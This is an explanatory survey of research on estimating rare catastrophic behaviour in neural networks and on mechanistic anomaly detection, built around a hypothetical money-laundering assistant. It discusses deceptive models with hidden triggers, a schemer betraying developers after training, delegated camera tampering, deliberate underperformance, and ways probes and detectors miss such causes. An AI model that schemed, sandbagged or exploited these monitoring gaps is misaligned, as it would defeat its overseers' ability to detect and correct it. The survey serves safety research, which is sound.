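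The Gaussian version approximates each layer's distribution with a multivariate bell curve, which requires only the average activity of each unit and the covariances, which measure how units vary together. At each step, the method calculates the averages and covariances the next layer would have if the previous approximation were exact. It then uses the bell curve with those values, which is the closest one to the layer's distribution as measured by KL divergence.

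Approximating even a single unit's output with a bell curve can greatly underestimate the chance of a rare event. Suppose a unit's input follows a standard bell curve, and the unit outputs the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output has an average of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. A bell curve with the same average and standard deviation gives the output a 25% chance of being negative, which is impossible. It also puts the chance of an output above 3 at about 4 in a million, more than 300 times lower than the true chance of 1.35 in 1,000.

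The next layer usually adds up the outputs of many such units, and a sum of many weakly related quantities is often close to a bell curve, so the errors can shrink in a wide network. But this depends on how closely the quantities are related, as does another of the Alignment Research Center's examples. Suppose C flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 specific respects at once, and each respect is produced by a separate feature (a recognisable pattern of internal activity) in the model. If each feature is active 1% of the time and the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active at once is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No feasible amount of sampling could distinguish this from zero.

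That estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the features are independent. If one cause switched on all 20 features together, the true rate would be 1%, and the estimate would be too low by 38 orders of magnitude. The covariances could show this if the features tended to occur together in ordinary inputs, but a more complicated dependence might not show up in them.

The Alignment Research Center gives an example of a dependence that the layer-by-layer method misses completely. Suppose h is a complicated function that looks random and equals 1 for half of all inputs. The first layer calculates h(x) and passes it on along with x. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 1. But the approximation can't represent such a complicated relationship between x and h(x), so it treats the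 two results as independent coin tosses. Two coin tosses match half the time, so the estimate is 0.5.

The error occurs because the method discards information about how the network calculated each value. The Alignment Research Center therefore hopes to analyse all the layers together. Such a method could detect that both layers calculate the same function, treat h(x) as a single coin toss and get the correct answer of 1.

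Analysing the layers together creates a different problem. If the approximation allows combinations of activity that no input can produce, it may predict failures that never happen, for example in a network that checks its own results for consistency. But an approximation limited to combinations that some input produces can give a positive estimate only by including an actual failing input. Suppose a function is equally likely to be 0 for all N inputs or 1 for exactly one of them, and no practical method can tell which. A reasonable estimate of the chance that a random input gives 1 is 1/(2N), but a method restricted to real inputs would usually have to estimate zero. The Alignment Research Center suggests using summary quantities, such as averages and covariances, without requiring that any real distribution match all of them.

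### A comparison on small language models

Wu and Hilton compared methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The event to predict was the model giving its highest score to a particular token (a word or word fragment) as the next one in the text, which is harmless and easy to check. They used eight kinds of input, including Python code, Spanish words and strings of hexadecimal digits, and drew each input token independently.

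For each model and kind of input, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find each output token's true rate, then chose 256 target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method had a budget equivalent to 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually have estimated a target's rate as zero.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One sampled input tokens more often if they tended to raise the target token's score, and treated each position in the text separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raised the score. The random walk could find tokens that matter only in combination, for example when the target becomes likely if the last two tokens are the same.

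Wu and Hilton's main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split the activity in the model's final hidden layer on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. If one request involves an unusual client and another an unusual way of asking, recombining their parts creates a synthetic case that has both. This turns 65,536 real inputs into about 4.3 billion synthetic cases, which a sorting trick makes quick to check. A simpler baseline fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

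Both importance sampling methods beat the recombination method, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token. Jones and colleagues also found that a bell curve did worse than a method that concentrated on the extremes, so in both cases typical behaviour was a poor guide to rare behaviour.

Wu and Hilton's scoring makes the ranking of the methods less certain. Their loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true rate and q is now the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Many estimates were zero, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have the true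 rates, which the method is supposed to find.

Parulekar and Liu reran the comparison with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, and added a method based on splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method starts with a population of activation patterns and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It copies the survivors, varies the copies slightly and repeats the selection with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the patterns survive each of six rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, even though the event measured in each round has a one-in-ten chance.

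| Method | Result in Wu and Hilton | Behaviour on rare tokens in Parulekar and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | Better of the top two on smaller models | Estimates often fell to zero |
| Importance sampling, random walk | Better of the top two on larger models | Estimates often fell to zero |
| Recombined activity | Third | Estimates were usually too high |
| Bell curve | Barely better than a constant guess | Not tested |
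| Splitting | Not tested | Closest to the truth on average, but more scattered |

When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, recombination beat splitting because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on how harmful each kind of error is. The company might prefer an estimate that is usually too high, since investigating a few innocent clients does less harm than helping clients launder money.

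Splitting still depends on an assumed distribution of activations. Parulekar and Liu used one that makes extreme values more common than a bell curve does, because real activations contain many outliers. With a bell curve, the typical error in their tuning runs was about five times as large. Even their chosen distribution led to some severe underestimates, especially for hexadecimal strings, which they traced to a poor match with the real activations.

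These results are all far from the case of a financial assistant. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that developers could filter out a single dangerous token, and that their main concern is behaviour that involves long outputs and actions in the world. Parulekar and Liu describe two other 2026 projects that estimate the probability of complete outputs. One of them, by Angell and colleagues, alters a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then uses importance sampling to correct for this. It needs far fewer samples than plain sampling, but it estimates the risk for one fixed prompt, so someone still has to find that prompt.

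### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center kept working on methods that examine a network's internals, although importance sampling did better in its own experiments. Hilton explained why using the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. To catch it by testing, developers would need an input that makes the model infer that date, and a capable model might detect inconsistencies in fake newspapers. A method that examines the internals might find the part that checks the date without needing an input that passes the check. Some cryptographic functions make the search for such an input hopeless in principle.

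In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling. *Competing with sampling* introduced the idea behind this goal, called the matching sampling principle. According to Hilton, if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some mechanistic algorithm should be able to estimate it at least as well.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition here, but Hilton describes it as reasoning by deduction. Sampling is inductive. If a model fails on 3 of 1,000 inputs, the tester assumes that the unknown cause of those failures will produce others at a similar rate. A mechanistic algorithm would have to identify the cause. Hilton defends the principle by arguing that sampling is a blind search, so an algorithm that uses the network's structure should do no worse.

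For the principle to hold, the algorithm may need advice that points out the relevant structure, because a hidden trigger can be practically impossible to find from the weights alone. The advice might come from the process that created the network, which would help a developer who has kept full training records but would be a problem for a company that bought its assistant from someone else.

An algorithm that only matches plain sampling would not be good enough for rare harm, at least if squared error is the measure. For a failure rate p and N samples, sampling has an expected squared error of about p/N, while always guessing zero has a squared error of p². For a rate of one in a million and 100,000 samples, these are 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹², so guessing zero has a tenth of the error but gives no information about the risk. The stronger versions of the principle that Hilton describes set a much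 harder standard, since they would require the algorithm to match any sampling method, including importance sampling.

The best evidence so far comes from untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks of this kind, with random noise as input. Their algorithm extends the Gaussian method by tracking cumulants through the network, without running it on any inputs. Cumulants are quantities that summarise a distribution. The first are averages, the second are covariances, and later ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

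For networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did, for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers of that width, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, because errors build up with depth. The theory predicts that making the network wide enough would restore the advantage at any fixed depth.

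Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on rare events by estimating how often an output would exceed a high threshold. They gave it about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Its typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in that many samples. It outperformed every other method they tried until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer than that.

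But a random network has no learned trigger, so these results do not show that the method could find one. The Alignment Research Center had warned in 2024 that treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate of its chance of catastrophe, because training selects the weights for a purpose. It plans to start with an estimate for a random network and revise it step by step with the information that training used. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an unsolved problem. The center has also launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve the algorithms, also for random networks.

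### Which inputs should the estimate cover?

All these methods need a distribution D, and the choice can change the answer enormously. The obvious choice for the company is its real mix of clients. Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, doubts in the critique *Low Probability Estimation* that reading a network can give an accurate rate for real inputs. Suppose an analysis shows that a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in 8 of a trillion prompts. But people who write unkind prompts may also write untrue ones, and that correlation can't be found by reading the model.

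The same objection applies to the earlier importance sampling example. The rate was one in a million only because the three details were independent. If the same clients tended to have all three, the true rate could be as high as 1%. The company could check this by searching its records for clients with all three details, which takes much less computation than running the assistant on every request. But this works only if the details correspond to something in the records, and Matolcsi points out that the organisation wants a method that works even when the features have no meaning people can recognise.

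According to Matolcsi, the Alignment Research Center replies that an estimate needs to include a correlation only if the model itself has in some sense learned it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it means giving up on predicting ordinary misbehaviour, since a model probably hasn't learned how often users will provoke it. The objection seems right for the laundering assistant, which has no need to learn how common such clients are unless it has a plan that depends on meeting them.

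Developers can instead choose D to expose failures. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding noise to the training inputs or using a red team's process for generating attacks. If that process would produce a catastrophic input once in a trillion attempts, the red team will almost certainly never see one, but a good estimator could still detect the risk. Developers could use the resulting estimate to compare models, or try to reduce it in training, but it would not predict how often real users will encounter the failure.

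Matolcsi objects that it is very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every input is realistic, and even harder to guess that a model will misbehave somewhere in it. Hilton responds to the first difficulty by saying that only some of the inputs have to be realistic. Developers who want to imitate the news in 2032 do not know who will be president, so they could randomise the name and any other detail they are unsure of. The model may treat at least one of the resulting combinations as real.

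This makes D easier to write but the probability much harder to estimate. If ten details each have 100 possible values and only one combination is convincing, the chance of drawing it is 10⁻²⁰. Hilton hopes the estimator would detect, for example, three units that each respond to one detail and would together cause the harmful behaviour. It would not need to identify what activates each one. That would work for a model with this structure, but no experiment has yet shown it working in a trained language model.

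Randomising the details also requires developers to know which ones matter. A model could misbehave only after an event that they never think to include, or one they cannot produce, such as the solution to an unsolved mathematical problem. The Alignment Research Center accepts that its current suggestions would miss some of these cases. It hopes eventually to predict future inputs as well as the model can, so that the estimate also covers any event the model can predict.

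### How accurate does the estimate need to be?

Matolcsi's most serious doubt is whether anyone can calculate the probability at all, even when D is simple. Suppose someone prompts ChatGPT with ten words picked at random from an English dictionary and wants to know how likely it is to write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you". The distribution is easy to write down, and the words are independent, as in Wu and Hilton's experiments. But a model could reach that ending through a vast number of different stories, and Matolcsi sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the web while it writes, the probability depends on what it finds.

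The output probabilities that Jones and colleagues used would help with part of this. A developer could generate many replies and calculate how likely the model was to add the sentence at the end of each one. But a few strange stories in which the sentence fits naturally may account for most of the total probability, and a sample could easily miss them.

The Alignment Research Center does not claim that it can calculate such probabilities precisely. It argues that a catastrophic action is usually so complicated that a harmless model would almost never produce one by accident, while a deceptive model would sometimes produce one deliberately. If the harmless model's rate were 10⁻⁴⁰ and the deceptive model's were 10⁻¹², an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a million and still separate them. This is a good reason to accept rough estimates, but some errors would still be too large. In the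 example of the 20 features, wrongly assuming independence caused an error of 38 orders of magnitude, which is more than the 28 between the two models' rates.

The organisation's standard is that its estimates should be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi spent a year there and still could not explain exactly what this means. If a scheming model has its own estimate of how likely its signal is to appear, developers would benefit from knowing it. But extracting that estimate would be much the same problem as extracting any other belief the model is hiding, and Matolcsi does not see how following distributions through the layers would help.

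The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* responds that much of what is now central to the center's work came after Matolcsi's critique. The results on random networks weaken the complaint that methods of this kind never beat sampling, but they don't address the complaint about real inputs, because the inputs in those experiments were random noise with a known formula. Wu and colleagues describe real data, which developers can sample but can't write down as a formula, as another key challenge for their approach.

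## Can a model's internal activity show that a good score has an unusual cause?

The company needs a signal on each request to decide which clients to investigate, and even a perfect estimate of the laundering rate would not provide one. The output may not provide one either. Suppose the assistant prepares accounts for two clients and both sets of books balance, one because the money came from lawful sales and the other because the assistant arranged transfers until they did. Both outputs get the same score. But the assistant produced them differently, and some of that difference may be visible in its activations, the numbers that a network's units compute as they process an input.

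Researchers have proposed two ways to look for signs of an unusual cause in a model's internal activity. A supervised probe learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs only examples that people trust to be normal. It flags an input when the model's activity does not fit the explanation of its usual good behaviour.

### Probes that learn from labelled cases

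A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation in a layer by a learned weight, adds up the results and a learned constant, and converts the total into a probability of harm. This probability is σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w the weights, b the constant and σ the function used earlier to turn reward scores into preferences. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the model unchanged. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. A probe resembles a representation-aware loss predictor, but it is trained to predict labels of harm instead of the loss.

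The labels determine what a probe can detect. Anthropic's classifier for sleeper agents was a probe of this kind, and Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a variant in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained the probe on statements labelled as correct or as common misconceptions, then used its score to tell whether Mistral 7B, a small language model, was answering questions properly or following a faulty rule they had taught it. The average AUROC was 0.642, where guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.743 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but 0.447 on addition and 0.497 on multiplication.

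This may be because a mistake about a city resembles a common misconception more than a wrong sum does. Johnston and colleagues found the probe much less effective in their setting than Anthropic's had been on sleeper agents. Their result is little evidence of how well a probe would work if it were trained on labels for the behaviour it has to catch.

The company could get such labels from its investigator, but only one request in a million involves laundering, so it would wait a long time for the first case. It could instead have a red team play launderers. But a probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, so it might learn to recognise staged requests rather than laundering. An earlier version of the data that Johnston and colleagues used had a similar flaw. Every normal example contained the name Alice and every faulty one the name Bob, so a detector could do well just by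 checking for "Alice".

### The diamond in the vault

Filan (2023) introduces an interview with the researcher Mark Xu by asking whether we can detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like. Xu had worked with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on a proposal for doing this, which ARC published in 2022 as *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

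In the proposal's example, a diamond sits in a vault with several cameras, and a model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. Sometimes the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, and sometimes because someone will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The diamond's owner wants to tell these cases apart.

The owner first collects situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. The owner then explains why the model predicts such a specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, the cameras agree from different angles, and the diamond keeps its shape over time. The explanation has to show how these weights, given these inputs, produce the pattern, not just that training made the model match reality. For example, the model might represent a stable arrangement of atoms and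 compute how light reflects from it.

When the model later predicts a picture of the diamond in a new situation, the owner checks whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom copy would not fit the explanation. The original arrangement of atoms stayed the same because small disturbances could not change it, whereas the swap was an enormous disturbance that happened to leave everything looking the same.

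ARC is looking for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual. The assistant might treat a client with a strange business normally, while a client who looks ordinary might trigger the laundering.

### Testing one case against many reasons

A real model would have many reasons for its predictions, and the trusted examples might include a little unnoticed tampering. ARC therefore proposes a cautious test. The developers choose a small number ε larger than the share of trusted cases with a bad cause. A set of reasons counts as plausibly good if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the good behaviour in the trusted data. For a new input, the developers find the plausibly good set that explains the least of the model's behaviour. The input passes if even that set explains the behaviour.

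Suppose the assistant's books balance for four reasons in the trusted data: salaries (70% of cases), business income (29.94%), inheritances (0.05%) and transfers that the assistant arranged to hide something (0.01%). If ε is 0.02%, a plausibly good set can leave out the concealing transfers but none of the other reasons. The test would then flag a new client whose books balance because of concealing transfers, and pass one whose books balance because of an inheritance. If ε is 0.1%, a set could leave out inheritances as well, so the test would flag both clients.

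The developers need to know only roughly how common the bad reasons are, not which ones they are. A few undetected launderers in the trusted data would therefore do no damage, which is an advantage over a reward model that learns to score them highly. But the test can't separate a bad reason from an honest one that is just as rare. ARC gives the extreme case of a billion equally common honest reasons with ε at one in a billion, where any one of them looks as suspicious as tampering. The test also needs limits on what counts as a reason. If the developers could add or remove individual cases from a set at will, they could always find a plausibly good set that left out the new input.

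All this assumes that someone can produce the explanation. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the problem into three parts: defining what an explanation is, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a given case happened because of a particular explanation. It calls the second part the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because no simple intuition suggests that it is feasible.

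### Safe distillation

It is often unclear what should count as an anomaly, so ARC also studies an easier problem called safe distillation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a critique by the former ARC researcher Matolcsi, describes the set-up, in which a trusted model T solves tasks by reasoning for a long time. Developers train a smarter model U to solve the same tasks much faster, but they worry that U gives good answers only during training. They want a detector that takes no longer than U and flags cases where U's answer differs from the one T would give.

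An anomaly has an exact definition here, because T's answer determines whether each case is one. If T needs an hour to review a client's transfers and the assistant needs a few seconds, the detector has to predict the result of T's review in those few seconds. This is possible in principle because U learned to reproduce T's answers, so some part of its activity may still represent the right answer when its output is wrong.

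Finding that part is difficult. ARC's rough idea was to match pieces of U's computation with pieces of T's that play the same role. Matolcsi objects that two systems can agree without sharing any such pieces. For example, U could be a strong chess network and T a search through every possible continuation. They would often choose the same move, but it is hard to imagine which of U's activations would correspond to a step in the search. If the models can also use the internet or consult people, the reasons for their agreement lie partly outside both models.

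The chess example shows that the matching cannot work for every pair of models, but it is weaker evidence about two language models with similar training, which might well represent a client's income in similar ways. Matolcsi thinks the matching is just as unlikely to work for them, because U might answer in a single pass through the network while T writes out a long chain of reasoning. No experiment has settled the question. ARC regards safe distillation as something it must solve on the way to the general problem, so failure here would be a bad sign for the rest of the plan.

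### Experiments on quirky models

Researchers have no method for finding explanations, so they have to test anomaly detection with statistical substitutes. Johnston and colleagues assumed that an unusual cause would make a model's internal activity an outlier compared with its activity on trusted examples.

The researchers trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that each came with a character's name. The models learned to answer correctly when the name was one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to follow a faulty rule that gave the right answer only some of the time when it was one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detectors' trusted examples were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with the other 12 names of each kind, so a detector could not succeed by memorising names or questions.

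The simplest measurement Johnston and colleagues tried was the activations themselves. They also tried attribution, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the activity in part of the network were replaced by its average. A third method used sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a long list of features with only a few active at a time. The researchers also measured how far rephrasing a question shifted the answer.

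They then scored how unusual each measurement was. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ contains their variances and covariances. This distance takes account of which activations usually rise together. Suppose two activations both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both equal 1.5, the distance is about 1.5. If one is 1.5 and the other −1.5, it is about 6.7, although neither value is unusual alone. Another score, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are.

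The table gives the AUROC for each task, averaged over the detectors, along with the best detector's result, all rounded to two decimal places.

| Task | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
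| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Detection was good on arithmetic for both models, but on the other tasks it was mixed for Mistral and mostly close to chance for Llama. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The best results also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a developer with no labelled anomalies would not know which detector to pick.

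Some of the failures have explanations other than weak detectors. Llama did not learn to treat the two kinds of name differently on hemispheres or science questions, so there was nothing to detect. Almost all the easy science questions also had the answer "true" and almost all the hard ones "false", an accidental shift that could cause errors in any detector. But Llama did learn the faulty rule for populations and sentiment, and detection was still poor on both.

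The most relevant result comes from questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. On these, the output was the same as it would have been for an Alice-like name, and only the cause differed. The Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations gave an AUROC of 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on those where the answers differed, so the internal activity separated the two modes about as well when the outputs matched. However, the detectors may have picked up how the model represents the two groups of names rather than a difference in its reasoning. When Johnston and colleagues used many names of each kind instead of one, detection got worse on most tasks.

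Detectors that relied on activations mostly failed in the same cases. Across Mistral's tasks and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97, so running both would add little. Attribution was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution and only 0.513 with activations. However, simply combining attribution and activations did not improve results overall.

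The company should be especially careful with the highest average in the study, 0.936 for Mistral, because the detector that achieved it also used unlabelled test data in which anomalies were common. It looked for directions in which the activity varied more than in the trusted data. Suppose the faulty rule shifts an activation by ten standard deviations. If half of the unlabelled inputs are anomalous, the variance rises from 1 to 26, which is easy to spot, but if one in a million is anomalous, it rises only to 1.0001. Detectors that used only trusted data would not depend on how common laundering is, but they averaged at most about 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama.

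Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and better tests. Llama was the more capable of the two models and the harder one to monitor. It would be worrying if more capable models were generally harder to monitor, but two models are too few to show whether they are.

### Honest behaviour for new reasons

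An anomaly detector can also flag good behaviour for being unusual. ARC points out that the diamond may have stayed safe in the trusted examples because nobody tried to steal it. If the model then stops a real robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag this just as it would flag tampering.

Matolcsi gives the example of a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond and a model that shoots them down with its own swarm. Matolcsi doubts that any natural boundary would class this defence as normal and camera tampering as anomalous. Others at ARC agreed that outlandish cases would raise false alarms but expected them to be rarer, whereas Matolcsi expected a false alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. Matolcsi admits that, without a working algorithm, it is unclear whether the disagreement is meaningful. For the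 assistant, a client selling a patent might be the equivalent of a new drill if nobody in the trusted data had sold one.

ARC's original answer was to use more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in front of a camera. If nobody steals it, or if a clever defence stops the thief, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe. If a robber fakes both readings, they match even though the diamond is not safe. A detector could look for the earliest point at which the causes of the two readings meet, and accept a new defence as long as its effects pass through that point. Similarly, a client's bank records and a supplier's records normally match because a sale took place. The detector could accept a client's first sale of a patent, as long as the records matched because of that sale.

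ARC's later proposal relies on tampering being fragile. Developers could ask a powerful predictor what the cameras would show if the model took only some of its planned actions, and contradictory pictures would indicate tampering. If an honest model took only half of its actions, the vault door might stay unlocked and the diamond might disappear, but all the cameras would show it missing. If a tampering model took only half of its actions, one camera might show the diamond while another showed an empty vault. Similarly, if the assistant carried out only half of an honest plan, a bill might go unpaid, whereas half of a scheme to conceal something might leave two sets of records that contradict each other.

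Matolcsi calls this a clever idea that may be useful in some cases, and supports related experiments in which researchers add noise to a model's activations to see whether the noise exposes deception. But checking every subset of a plan quickly becomes impractical, since a plan with 30 transfers has about a billion subsets. Matolcsi is not very worried about this and expects an efficient search could find the revealing subsets.

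Honest models that defend the cameras may be a bigger problem. If the robber is trying to tamper with the cameras and the model protects all of them, deleting half of the model's actions leaves some unprotected. The pictures would then contradict each other, and the honest model would appear to have tampered with the cameras. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

The test can also miss a model that delegates the tampering. If the model hires people to do it, deleting the instruction to hire them prevents all the tampering, so the cameras still agree. ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as the step in which the hired people reach the second camera. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest explanation also depends on facts such as constant gravity, and nobody knows whether deleting gravity would produce a contradictory picture.

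Explanations that rely on someone's goals have a similar weakness. We expect a shop to have food because competent people want to stock the shelves, and most of us know little more than that. But "the books balance because a competent assistant wants them to" is true for both the honest client and the launderer. To distinguish the two, an explanation would have to include how the assistant made the books balance.

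### Does a schemer always act for the same reason?

ARC also hoped to detect deceptive alignment. Its example is a model that predicts videos but wants to increase the number of paperclips in the world. During training, the model predicts accurately because it expects this to help it survive. After deployment, it gives false predictions that help a robot rebellion. ARC hoped that these two behaviours would have different mechanisms. In training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. Once it turns on its developers, its answers vary with its strategy.

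Matolcsi replies that the model may be acting for its usual reason throughout, which is to gain power in the long run. It may also have committed small, invisible acts of sabotage during training, so even a large betrayal would not be completely new.

Whether ARC's test flags a betrayal depends on how finely the explanation divides the model's reasoning. If a single reason, "the assistant calculates what will benefit it", accounts for all the good behaviour in the trusted data, no plausibly good set can leave it out. The betrayal then passes the test because the same reason explains it. If the explanation separates calculations that end in honesty from those that end in betrayal, a plausibly good set can leave out the calculations that end in betrayal, and the test flags it. A finer division catches more schemers but also makes more honest behaviour look new. Matolcsi doubts that any division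 solves both problems, and ARC has not shown that one does.

In an update on its work, the Alignment Research Center lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan and says it has mostly set it aside for now. The Center says nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture or produced serious evidence for it, although many of its researchers still think it is possible. Most of them are working on the earlier problem of explaining why a model gets a low loss.

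### Explaining the model before judging the case

Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes a plan in which researchers would find mechanistic explanations for how a powerful network behaves in training, use those explanations to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then use the predictions to define a better loss function.

In the last stage, Christiano wants the training loss to include how the model would behave in situations that developers cannot recreate in a laboratory. Today, developers minimise the loss on inputs they can collect, and adjust the data or the training method in the hope that the model also behaves well on others. For the assistant, the new loss could include an estimate of what happens when a launderer arrives and nobody is watching. Training against an estimate also creates pressure to exploit its errors, as it does with reward models, so the Alignment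 Research Center says the estimator would have to withstand that pressure.

Such an estimator could also monitor single cases without any definition of an anomaly. Christiano gives the example of a chess program that deliberately plays badly in some games. The estimated chance of winning would fall in those games, even though the explanation would contain no statement that the program had stopped trying, because it includes the mechanisms by which trying leads to winning. Similarly, developers could estimate how likely an incident would be to look terrible if someone investigated it, and the estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over.

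For each client, the company could ask what the investigator would conclude after a week with the accounts. A good answer would make the slow evaluator's judgement available for every request, but it would not help with a scheme that the investigator would also miss. Christiano acknowledges this limit and says that dealing with it would eventually mean judging the causes of what people observe as well as the observations, which was the original aim of anomaly detection.

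The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every surprising behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, as most mathematicians and physicists believe about their own subjects. Christiano thinks this is very likely to be true. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, so developers could train an explanation alongside the network with a similar amount of compute. He considers this assumption much riskier and gives it a less than 50% chance of being true.

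Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI that is broadly better than humans makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If ARC's plan fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He presents the plan as a backup in case existing safety methods stop working before AI reaches that level, which he gives a 20% to 30% chance.

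These odds are low, and the current state of the research supports a low estimate, since ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks it has studied. Before Christiano's return, Matolcsi put the chance of success at roughly zero, while admitting that this might sound overconfident.

### Facts with no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi's greatest fear for the programme is that an explanation could miss deception by taking too much for granted. The full explanation of why a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" involves an election and the history that led to it, none of which happened inside the network. An explanation of the network therefore has to accept some patterns in the data without explaining them. But researchers who accept that "Obama" follows "Barack" might also accept that the model behaves well when asked to, even if that good behaviour is deceptive.

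In 2025, ARC proposed giving the search for explanations a limited budget and rewarding it for explaining whatever mattered most. Matolcsi saw no way to set the rewards. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity explains both. If the search were rewarded for finding that connection, it could use its whole budget rediscovering physics without ever explaining the deception.

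Hilton, who leads research at ARC with Christiano, largely accepted the criticism. He said that false alarms in anomaly detection and the problem of brute facts were among the objections that worried him most. Matolcsi had criticised the full plan for detecting deception, but Hilton's case for the work did not depend on that plan. He argued that a formal theory of explanation good enough to apply to neural networks would very probably be useful for something, and that anomaly detection was partly a way to test such a theory. Matolcsi replied that brute facts would be a problem even for this smaller goal. Hilton agreed that any realistic use would have to deal with them, because realistic models learn from real data. He still expected the problem to become clearer once researchers had a working notion of explanation, but thought some work on both should happen at the same time.

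Christiano took a bolder position in his 2026 reply, saying that ARC no longer accepts brute facts about computations, only about data that comes from outside. In 2025, ARC might have accepted as a brute fact that a chess queen is worth nine pawns. Now it wants to calculate from the networks and the rules how much losing a queen lowers a program's chance of winning, more accurately than it could by playing a set of test games.

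Among facts about the outside world, Christiano proposes preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, and a tiny part of the network represents it. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it precisely requires describing the model. Under this preference, an explanation would have to derive the good behaviour from something else, such as the model's planning and memory.

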